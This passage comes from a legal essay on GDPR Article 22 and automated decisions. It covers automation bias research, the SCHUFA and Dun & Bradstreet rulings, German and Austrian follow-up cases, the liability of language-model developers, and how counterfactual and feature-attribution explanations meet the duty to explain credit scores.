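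Experiments suggest that this is common. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Participants saw recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. People who worked with a biased system favoured the same group as the system did up to 90% of the time. In some conditions the bias influenced even those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Professional recruiters might be more careful, because the participants would not have to work with the people they chose.

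Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an automated system, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists were all qualified to disagree with the system and had the authority to do so. The researchers had arranged for it to suggest the wrong category for 12 of 40 scans. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

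*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, provides evidence on the other side from a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody had told the workers. They were still less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information to compare with the score, such as what the caller had told them. This supports the guidelines' position that reviewers should consider all the relevant data.

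A human review can be genuine even if the reviewer rarely disagrees with the system. Job centres in Poland used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They may have been rubber-stamping the results, or they may have thought the system was usually right. We would need to know what they did when it was wrong to tell which. A controller could find out by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work, as the radiology experiment did, but neither the GDPR nor the guidelines require this.

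Defenders of Article 22 reply that regulators and courts look at what happens in practice rather than the procedure on paper. The Amsterdam judgments support them. Uber had written protocols and two reviewers for each case, but lost because it could not show what the reviewers had done. Because the company bears the burden of proof, relying on a nominal reviewer is a risky defence. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice also gave people another way to invoke Article 22 by treating the score itself as the decision in some circumstances.

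This answer works well against an obvious sham, once somebody investigates. But the French drivers complained in 2020 and the AP didn't fine Uber for the automated decisions until 2026, and most people whom software turns down have no human rights organisation to complain for them. The answer also does little about conscientious reviewers who defer too readily to the software. An officer who reads every application, understands the score and agrees with it 99 times out of 100 probably satisfies the guidelines. If the score is biased, the officer may pass most of the bias on, and the applicant will have lost the protection of Article 22 because of a review that made no difference.

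### Language models and agents

The same test applies to language models, whatever they produce. Two Dutch lawyers, Stevens and Groeneveld (2024), distinguish developing generative AI from using its output. In their view, the law leaves room for development, but a widening ban on automated decisions applies to the use of the output.

Suppose an employer has a language model rank 2,000 job applications, and a recruiter reads only the top 50. However carefully the recruiter considers those 50, the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 1,950 applicants. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers, so those applicants have a strong case that the article applies to them. The employer might rely on the contract exception if the number of applications made human reading impractical, but it would then have to let rejected applicants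 request human review.

It is harder to judge a system that gives the recruiter a summary of each application and a recommendation with reasons. A recruiter who reads only the summary has not considered all the relevant data, because the summary leaves some of it out. The reasons can also mislead, because a language model's explanation may not match what led to its recommendation. A loan officer who sees only a score knows that something is missing, but a fluent paragraph about an applicant's "limited leadership experience" can look like a complete assessment, and the recruiter would have to open the CV to find out if it was wrong.

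Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. An agent on a platform could detect unusual payments, write to the account holder, read the reply and close the account. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that an AI store manager had fired an employee. A manager who writes an agent's instructions or approves its use has set a policy but has not considered any particular person's case. The same is true of a supervisor who approves 300 closures with one click. A second model that checks the first adds no human involvement, however good it is. The interview that defeated the fourth driver's claim counted as human involvement because a human was there, so an agent's exchange with an account holder would not count, even if it gave the person a better hearing than Uber gave its drivers.

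If an agent takes many small steps, it may be hard to say which one was the decision. For example, it could lower a seller's position in search results, delay payments and then close the account for inactivity. The court's approach to Uber's fares suggests assessing the combined effect of the steps.

### What the deployer must do, and what the test leaves out

A deployer that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to identify where its systems decide what happens to people in practice, including people whom a ranking drops before anyone looks at them. It needs reviewers with access to the original material and enough time, training and authority to disagree with the system. It should also record what reviewers considered and how often they changed the result, since Uber lost because it lacked such evidence. A deployer that prefers full automation must fit within an exception and give people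 a way to reach a human afterwards. All of this costs money, and the cost grows with the number of decisions, which is a problem for organisations that buy these systems to save staff time.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on how the model's output is used, not on how the developer trained the model or how accurate it is. A model trained on unlawfully collected data is treated the same as one trained with everyone's consent if their outputs are used in the same way. Article 22 covers decisions that an excellent model makes alone, but not those where a competent person properly reviews a poor model's output. Recital 71 asks for appropriate statistical procedures and measures against errors and discrimination, but it addresses the controller that does the profiling.

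A class action against Uber relies on different provisions to challenge automated decisions and the training of algorithms. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the writ, in which the Dutch foundation WIE International makes claims for people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. The foundation challenges the automated setting of pay and allocation of rides under Article 22. Economists it commissioned made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The foundation challenges the training of Uber's algorithms on drivers' data under Article 6, arguing that Uber had no legal ground, and under the duties to inform people. It wants Uber to destroy the data it used.

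The foundation can bring both claims against Uber because Uber built its system from its own drivers' data and then used it on them. The refused loan applicant, however, is dealing with a bank, a vendor and a developer. If the applicant proved that the bank's loan officer had accepted the model's output without meaningful review, the applicant would have a claim against the bank, but no say in how the developer had trained the model.

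## When the supplier of a score is treated as the decision-maker

Uber had to answer for its own software. But when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can say the other made the decision. The Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this situation in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

### A refused loan

In July 2018 a woman known in the case as OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan. SCHUFA gave TeamBank a score of 85.96% for her, and TeamBank rejected the application. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, TeamBank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her.

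SCHUFA calculates a person's score by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics, looking at how members of the group behaved in the past, and assuming the person will behave the same way.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. As the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. She then challenged the authority's decision in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

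### The Court's reasoning

The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn: a decision, automation and significant effects.

SCHUFA does not lend money, so it was not obvious that it had made a "decision". The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of a credit score calculation, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts that change their legal position, and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure".

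The Court needed only one paragraph for automation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which is automated by definition.

In assessing the score's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. A score that leads to refusal significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank, rather than the scoring company, sends the refusal.

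The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score under Article 15(1)(h), because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the final decision.

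The Court therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on the result to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

After the ruling, having a person take the final decision does not by itself keep a score outside Article 22. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee took the final decision on OQ's loan, and that companies had assumed such a step would keep them outside the article. The judgment does not mention an employee, but an employee's involvement would not have changed the Court's view on automation, which concerned how SCHUFA produced the score. A human at the bank can still matter, because if a loan officer really weighs the whole application, the bank relies less on the score, and the score may no longer count as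 a decision.

The Court also settled the dispute over whether Article 22 forbids automated decisions or only lets people object to them. It held that the article is a "prohibition in principle" that applies without anyone having to invoke it. This matters a great deal to SCHUFA, which handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, because any score on which a customer draws strongly is unlawful from the start unless an exception applies.

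The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of the German federal data protection act (BDSG) might provide the exception for decisions authorised by national law. It doubted that section 31 was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left the question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or lacks a legal ground.

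### Objections to the test

Lenders and their lawyers dispute the premise that a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. The CJEU did not investigate that premise, because in a reference it relies on the national court's findings of fact. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that German consumer credit rules also require lenders to consider factors such as income, collateral and assets. TeamBank said the score was only one of many factors.

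A high refusal rate among people with low scores does not prove that the scores caused the refusals, since someone with several unpaid debts would probably fail the bank's own checks as well. The refusal rate among people with low scores but otherwise good applications would be more informative. OQ seems to have been one of these people, as she had kept up with her mortgage.

Under the ruling, a score is not a decision if the bank gives it little weight, so the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Nathan Genicot, writing for Verfassungsblog, points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores, and the agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it can know how a customer will use the score.

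Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers, along with the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores. This would be simpler, but it is hard to reconcile with a ruling that makes the third party's reliance part of the test. A more modest answer is that agencies can ask their customers how they use the scores, or restrict that use by contract. SCHUFA would have had little need to ask TeamBank, because OQ's score came from a special scorecard for EasyCredit loans that took account of TeamBank's past defaults.

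The threshold is also vague. The Court does not define "draws strongly" as a percentage, and elsewhere in the judgment it describes the score as playing a "determining role", which sounds stricter. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores clearly meets both descriptions, but it is much less clear whether a bank that refuses 60% meets either.

### The German courts

In Germany, the main disagreement has been about who must prove that the bank relied on the score. PayTechLaw found that several regional courts had sided with consumers:

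- In May 2024 the court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of a determining influence was enough.
- In March 2025 the court in Bamberg inferred the influence from SCHUFA's commercial role and from letters that banks had written. It prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by purely automated means and awarded €1,000.
- In April 2025 the court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded €3,000. The official headnotes to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) accept that a feeling of powerlessness can justify damages if automated processing lacks transparency and control.

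SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have been stricter with claimants. They require specific evidence that the score determined the decision, and have dismissed claims that lacked it.

These courts are right that the CJEU did not create a presumption, but the bank and the agency hold the evidence. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 08.09.2025* (2025), OLG München said that a person who wants to stop SCHUFA from using certain characteristics must show which data it actually used. Another Bavarian ruling, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), holds that an agency need not explain the logic of a score if there is no Article 22 decision. Applicants may therefore have to prove how the score affected them before they can get the information that would help them prove it. The Bayreuth approach avoids this problem because SCHUFA can ask its customers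 how they use its scores and rebut the presumption if those customers give the scores little weight.

OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, where she won on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after applying for the loan. The court applied Article 22 even though TeamBank had considered other factors. PPC Land reports that TeamBank requested the special score for every application and used it at several stages. The court reasoned that a lender has a special scorecard because standard scores do not predict well enough for its customers, and inferred that the lender gives the result substantial weight. It required the Hessian authority to act against SCHUFA for explaining too little, but let the authority choose the measures. The court also allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

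This was good evidence of reliance, but it will not be available in every case. Reliance would be harder to prove for a bank that buys the standard score and consults it once, at the end.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set 21 October 2026 as the date for its decision in four cases on whether and how far SCHUFA must tell people how it arrived at their scores, according to Janal (2026) in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*.

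### A German law on scoring

The German legislature responded by replacing section 31 with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. It is an express exception to Article 22 and covers both those who create scores and those who use them. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) contains the final text. Companies may not calculate these scores from:

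- sensitive data
- age, sex or name
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

A company that creates scores must tell people on request which data and criteria it used, which of them mattered most, what the score means and who received it. People also get the safeguards that the GDPR attaches to the contract and consent exceptions, including a decision by a human. They can exercise these rights against each company for its own decision, so a refused applicant could contest the score with the agency and the refusal with the bank.

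Under a separate provision, if any part of a consumer credit check is automated, the applicant can ask the lender for human intervention and an explanation of the check, including the logic of the automated part. This applies regardless of how strongly the lender relied on a score. For ordinary consumer loans, the provision closes much of the gap in protection that worried the CJEU, provided that the lender can get the explanation from the agency.

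The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, estimates that section 37a will affect about a dozen companies. It estimates that they will receive around 20,000 challenges a year and spend 15 minutes on each. Those 15 minutes include retrieving the data and writing a reply, which leaves little time for anyone to reconsider the case.

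The law has several critics. CRIF's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), an entry in the German lobby register by a credit agency, calls parts of an earlier draft contrary to EU law. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, argued that a later draft still failed to create legal certainty, and singled out its blanket ban on address data. The far-right AfD, which voted against the bill in committee, pointed out that the consent exception remains, and predicted that people would agree to wider use of their data to get better terms.

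It is also unclear whether Germany has the power to pass such a law. Article 22 lets a member state authorise automated decisions, but the Wiesbaden court had noted that this power does not extend to scores that are not decisions. Section 37a applies whether or not a customer draws strongly on a score. An agency therefore does not need to know how a customer will use the score, which avoids Genicot's problem. But the section's conditions may have no basis in EU law when the customer gives the score little weight.

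### Beyond bank lending

The CJEU confirmed its approach in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where the score supplier's customer was a mobile phone company. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the Court accepted that the phone company might be considered the ultimate decision-maker but still treated the calculation of the score as an automated decision. The case extended the test to a customer that was not a bank, but it still concerned credit scores.

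An Austrian regulator applied the test in September 2025, after complaints initiated by noyb. It barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. To comply, the agency has to find out which of its customers make such decisions.

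Noguera expects the ruling to affect health care, insurance, housing and employment. The CJEU's answer covers only credit agencies and the ability to pay, because the question did, but little in the court's reasoning is specific to credit. A company that rates job applicants is in much the same position as SCHUFA if employers reject nearly everyone with a low rating. The company decides how to calculate the rating, the employer often cannot explain it, and the applicant loses a chance at the job.

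### The vendor in the loan example

The test covers the vendor that scores the loan applicant if the vendor is a controller. The bank's software refuses everyone below the threshold, so the bank draws on the score as strongly as it could. If the vendor keeps its own consumer files, its scoring must fall within an exception under Article 22, and it must answer the applicant's questions about the scoring.

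If the vendor instead only processes the bank's data on the bank's instructions, the bank would have to answer for both the score and the refusal. SCHUFA was a controller that sent its scores to other controllers, and the Court did not say that a processor can make an Article 22 decision of its own. The bank may still not know how the vendor's software works, which is the problem the Court identified. But it can insist on that information in the contract, and it has a strong reason to do so if it could not otherwise answer the applicant.

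The bank has duties of its own even if the vendor is the decision-maker. PayTechLaw notes that claimants had so far sued only SCHUFA, but banks also have to consider whether they may use a score that the agency calculated unlawfully. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that an unlawful score does not automatically make the bank's use of it unlawful. The bank's position is weaker if it shared responsibility for the transfer or knew that the transfer was illegal.

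### The developer of a general model

Now suppose the vendor uses a general language model instead of its own scoring formula. It gives the model the applicant's file, asks for a number from 0 to 100, and sends that number unchanged to the bank, which refuses anyone below 60. The model determined the result, even though its developer trained it to do thousands of things and has never heard of the applicant.

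The argument for treating the developer as a decision-maker applies the SCHUFA test twice. The bank draws strongly on the vendor's score, and the vendor draws strongly on the model's output, since it adds nothing. The CJEU treated the company whose calculation determined the refusal as the decision-maker, even though another company sent it, and here that calculation takes place inside the model. The applicant also faces a similar gap in protection, because a vendor asked why the score was 41 can describe its prompt and the data it supplied, but not how the model got from them to 41. If vendors could avoid responsibility by using someone else's model, companies could divide up the work much as the Court feared.

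The main argument against extending the SCHUFA ruling to the model's developer is that it expanded the meaning of "decision" but not of "controller". SCHUFA, the company, collected the data, chose the factors and sold the result as a measure of creditworthiness, so nobody doubted that it was a controller. In our example, the vendor did all of this. It decided to score people, selected the information, wrote the prompt and chose the scale. The developer only supplied a tool that the vendor could equally have used to translate letters. Article 22 and the right to an explanation place their duties on controllers, so showing that the model had a decisive influence is not enough to bind the developer.

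The gap is also smaller than it was for OQ, who without the Court's ruling could not have required SCHUFA to explain the logic of the score. Our applicant already has a claim against the vendor or, if the vendor is a processor, against the bank. A vendor that cannot explain a score from a general model can use a simpler model or stop offering the score. The developer may not be able to explain the score either. It knows more about how it trained the model, but it cannot tell why this applicant got 41 just by having access to billions of numerical weights.

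The case against treating the developer as the decision-maker seems stronger for a truly general model, because that view follows the GDPR's division of roles and still leaves someone responsible to the applicant. The case weakens as the developer becomes more involved in scoring. A developer that adapts the model to a lender's repayment records, chooses which features of an application should count, and sells it as a credit scoring service would have made many of the choices that SCHUFA made. If it also scored named applicants for purposes it had helped to set, it could be a joint controller with the vendor, even if it called its model "general".

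### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The developer's legal position also depends on whether it hosts the model or lets customers download the weights, although the applicant would get the same score either way.

A developer that hosts the model is usually a processor of the applicant's data. It may also be able to change the model without the vendor's involvement. If an update lowers the scores of self-employed applicants by five points, some will fall below the bank's threshold even though neither the vendor nor the bank has changed anything. The developer can therefore influence who gets a loan. But any supplier that runs software on its own servers has some influence of this kind, and this does not by itself mean that the developer decides why and how to score people.

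If the developer also kept the applicant's file to improve its models, it would be a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own. The applicant could then ask the developer what data it held and object to the training. But this would not make the developer responsible for the refusal, because improving a model is a different purpose from scoring the applicant for a loan.

When a model's weights are downloadable, its developer may not know that the vendor exists. The developer has no file on the applicant to disclose or correct, and it cannot arrange for a human to review the score. Treating it as the decision-maker would give it duties it could not perform. If the weights contained personal data, the argument would change only partly, because the people in the training data are not necessarily the people applying for loans.

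A vendor has more control over a model it has downloaded than over one hosted by the developer. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and rerun an application with a higher income or one fewer debt to see how the score changes. It can run similar tests on a hosted model only while the developer keeps that version available. A vendor that relies on a hosted model should therefore negotiate access to old versions and notice of updates. A small vendor may have little chance of getting these terms from a large developer, but it would still have to answer the applicant.

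## What an explanation of the logic must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. There was no authoritative ruling on what that information had to include until February 2025, almost seven years after the regulation took effect, when the CJEU ruled in a dispute about a mobile phone contract.

### A phone contract in Vienna

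In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her anything more than it already had.

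On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that D&B should have explained the logic, or at least given proper reasons why it could not. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused her request to enforce it because it thought D&B had already told her enough.

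CK then took the city to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the Vienna administrative court, which had to work out exactly what D&B must disclose. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

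The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check D&B's account. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure the GDPR required.

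### What the Court required

The CJEU held that a person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and show the person which of their data the controller used. A controller cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release on the ruling, adds that the person should be able to understand how the controller used the data.

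The Court also held that a controller does not comply merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. D&B could therefore not have complied by disclosing only the formula on the expert's list. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, so controllers remain free to explain their decisions in other ways.

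The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people express their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. The Court also compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch text refers to "useful" information and the Romanian to "relevant" information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

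The EU Court of Justice also said that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. This contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's 2017 view that the article covers only the general workings of a system. It also goes further than the Amsterdam court did in 2023, when that court asked Uber only for the factors it used and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

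The Court gave CK less help with checking whether D&B had told her the truth. She can verify her own data through the general right of access. If D&B had made a different profile of her for the phone company, she can also ask for that, and D&B must explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the score it gave her. But the Court did not entitle her to other people's scores. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false has to persuade an authority or a court to investigate.

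### Trade secrets

A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret of the controller or of anyone else. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

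Blasek (2025) notes in lecture slides that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also ranked the protection of trade secrets above the consumer's interest in transparency. The court treated SCHUFA's formula, the weights in it and the composition of its comparison groups as trade secrets. The decision applied the data protection act then in force, but under the GDPR a German court has to weigh the interests in each case.

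Explanations probably conflict less with trade secrets than credit agencies have suggested, because the Court does not want the agencies to send people the formula. Secrecy matters more when someone needs to check the explanation, because an authority may have to see the formula itself to verify that "the principles actually applied" really were applied. The Court's procedure allows the authority to do so without showing the formula to the applicant.

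### The sequel in Austria

Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for the country's credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It told the agencies to expect a high standard for explanations. A general description of the method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to relate to the individual's own case. The authority reminded the agencies that they would have to show it anything they claimed was secret, and that it could fine them for failing to explain or to cooperate.

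Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024) had suspended a similar case to wait for the CJEU. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the Austrian court ruled against an unnamed credit agency on 28 May 2025. The agency had told the complainant in 2018 that it made no automated decisions, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies two scores for the complainant, both indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy without specifying what was secret, and ignored the court's repeated requests to submit the material. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain.

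The authority's decision of 25 September 2025 on the credit agency KSV1870 is more specific about what an explanation must contain. The complainant, whom noyb (2025) represented, had applied through a service for an electricity and gas contract. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. When he asked why, KSV1870 listed the variables it used and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) calls this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. The authority also thought it was obvious to anyone that payment problems lower a rating and property raises it, as KSV1870 had explained.

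The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to tell the man which of his data it had used and which mathematical and statistical principles it had based the calculation on. KSV1870 also had to explain, in terms an average person would understand, how much each item mattered, how it affected the result, and what the score could mean for a contract. A counterfactual alone would not cover all of this. In October the Datenschutzbehörde made a very similar order against another credit agency. That order was not yet final when the authority published its annual report.

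The energy company had to meet the same requirements. It had told the man that it relied on KSV1870's score and referred him to the agency's information about it. The authority accepted that the company could lawfully automate its refusals under the contract exception, because checking even 6,000 applications a month by hand would have taken about 18 full-time employees. But an exception to the ban on automated decisions does not remove the duty to explain them. If other authorities agree, a bank that buys a score cannot meet that duty just by referring a refused applicant to the vendor.

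Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can claim an explanation. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025, because such scores are decisive in whether shops let customers pay by invoice or in instalments. The agency objected that the law could not apply just because the score might have contributed to some decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court agreed and annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should first have established that someone had made a specific automated decision about this man, and how it had affected him.

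This is a sensible reading of Article 22, but customers who never learn why a shop refused to let them pay by invoice may be unable to prove that the decision was automated. The presumption of reliance in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) would help them. The Austrian ruling also casts some doubt on the decision of May 2025, because that complainant's scores were very good and PPC Land mentions no refusal.

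CK would easily pass the test, because the phone company refused her a contract. But no later ruling in her case appears to have been published, so it is not known what D&B finally had to tell her.

### A worked example

An invented lender shows what the Court's standard means in practice. The lender uses two facts about each applicant, the number of payments they have missed and their annual income in thousands of euros. It first calculates

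z = 0.5 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.05 × income

and then converts z into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, the probability is 0.5. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 0.5, so it refuses everyone whose z is positive. The first row of the table gives the result for an applicant who has missed two payments and earns €30,000. The other rows show what her result would have been if one fact had been different.

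| Missed payments | Income (€ thousands) | z | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Refused |
| 1 | 30 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Granted |
| 2 | 42 | 0 | 0.50 | Granted, exactly at the threshold |

The lender could write to her: "We used two pieces of information, your two missed payments and your income of €30,000. Missed payments increase the estimated risk and a higher income reduces it. We estimated a 65% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse loans when the risk is above 50%. With one missed payment, the estimate would have been 45% and we would have granted the loan. With two missed payments, you would have needed an income of at least €42,000 to get the loan."

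This letter would very probably satisfy the Court. It identifies the data, describes the principles, and shows how a change in the data would have altered the result. It also helps her contest the refusal. If she missed only one payment, and the second was someone else's and recorded in her file by mistake, she knows that correcting the mistake would get her the loan.

The two lines of algebra would not do this, because they do not show which values the lender entered for her or where it set the threshold, and most people could not work out the effect of a missed payment from an expression with e in it. A full account of the process, from retrieving her file to rounding the result, would make the useful facts hard to find among the irrelevant ones. KSV1870's approach would be worse still, since she would learn only that her income might have had a positive, negative or neutral effect.

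A competitor who knew the general form of the model could work out all three numbers in the formula almost exactly from the three probabilities in the letter. To reveal less, the lender could leave out the percentages and give only the two changes that would have led to approval. If the model had hundreds of inputs, one letter would reveal very little, although a competitor might learn more by collecting many letters.

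### Counterfactuals and their limits

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this type of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They did not think the GDPR required it, but argued that it would help people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a better result. Their method searches for an altered version of the applicant who would get the desired result and who differs as little as possible from the real one. Formally, it looks for the data x′ that minimise

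λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the desired result. The first part penalises alterations that miss that result, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second part, d, measures the distance between the real and the altered data. It divides the change in each item by how much that item typically varies between people, and adds up the results. A company can run this search by querying the model, without examining its internal workings.

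There is usually more than one valid answer. The invented applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment or with €12,000 more income. To compare these changes, the search divides each by the amount that applicants typically vary. If missed payments typically vary by one, that change counts as 1. The income change counts as 0.8 if incomes typically vary by €15,000, so the search picks income, but it counts as 1.2 if they vary by €10,000, and the search then picks the missed payment.

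Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals for this reason. But the company that chooses which ones to give is normally the one whose decision the applicant may want to challenge. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined this discretion in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). If the lender's formula also included the applicant's postcode, the lender could give a true counterfactual about income without mentioning the postcode. The Court's requirement that people can see which data the controller used should prevent this omission, which is a good reason not to accept a counterfactual on its own.

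Counterfactuals are also less reliable as advice than as explanations. The one in the lender's letter changes only the applicant's income, but a person who earns €12,000 more may also have changed jobs or taken on a larger mortgage. A model that considers those facts might still reject the application. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the person applies again.

### Feature attribution and its limits

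Feature attribution divides responsibility for a result among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players according to what each contributes. For a simple sum like the lender's z, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and an average value.

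Suppose the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments and earns €40,000, which gives a z of −1.1. The refused applicant's z is 0.6, which is 1.7 higher. Her missed payments account for 1.2 of this gap and her income for 0.5, so the lender could tell her that missed payments were the main reason. Now suppose the lender instead compares her with its average successful applicant, who has missed 0.25 payments and earns €60,000. The gap grows to 2.9, of which missed payments account for 1.4 and income for 1.5. Income is now the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same.

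The list can also be misleading when inputs rise and fall together. If the lender retrained its model with both gross and taxable income, the model might split the weight it had given gross income evenly between the two. Applicants would get nearly the same scores as before, but the share attributed to gross income would drop by half. An applicant who looked only at the largest items on the list could conclude that income hardly mattered.

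Different attribution methods often disagree about the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets, including one of German credit applicants. The methods frequently differed on which inputs mattered most, and sometimes on whether an input had raised or lowered the result. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them. Many used the method they preferred.

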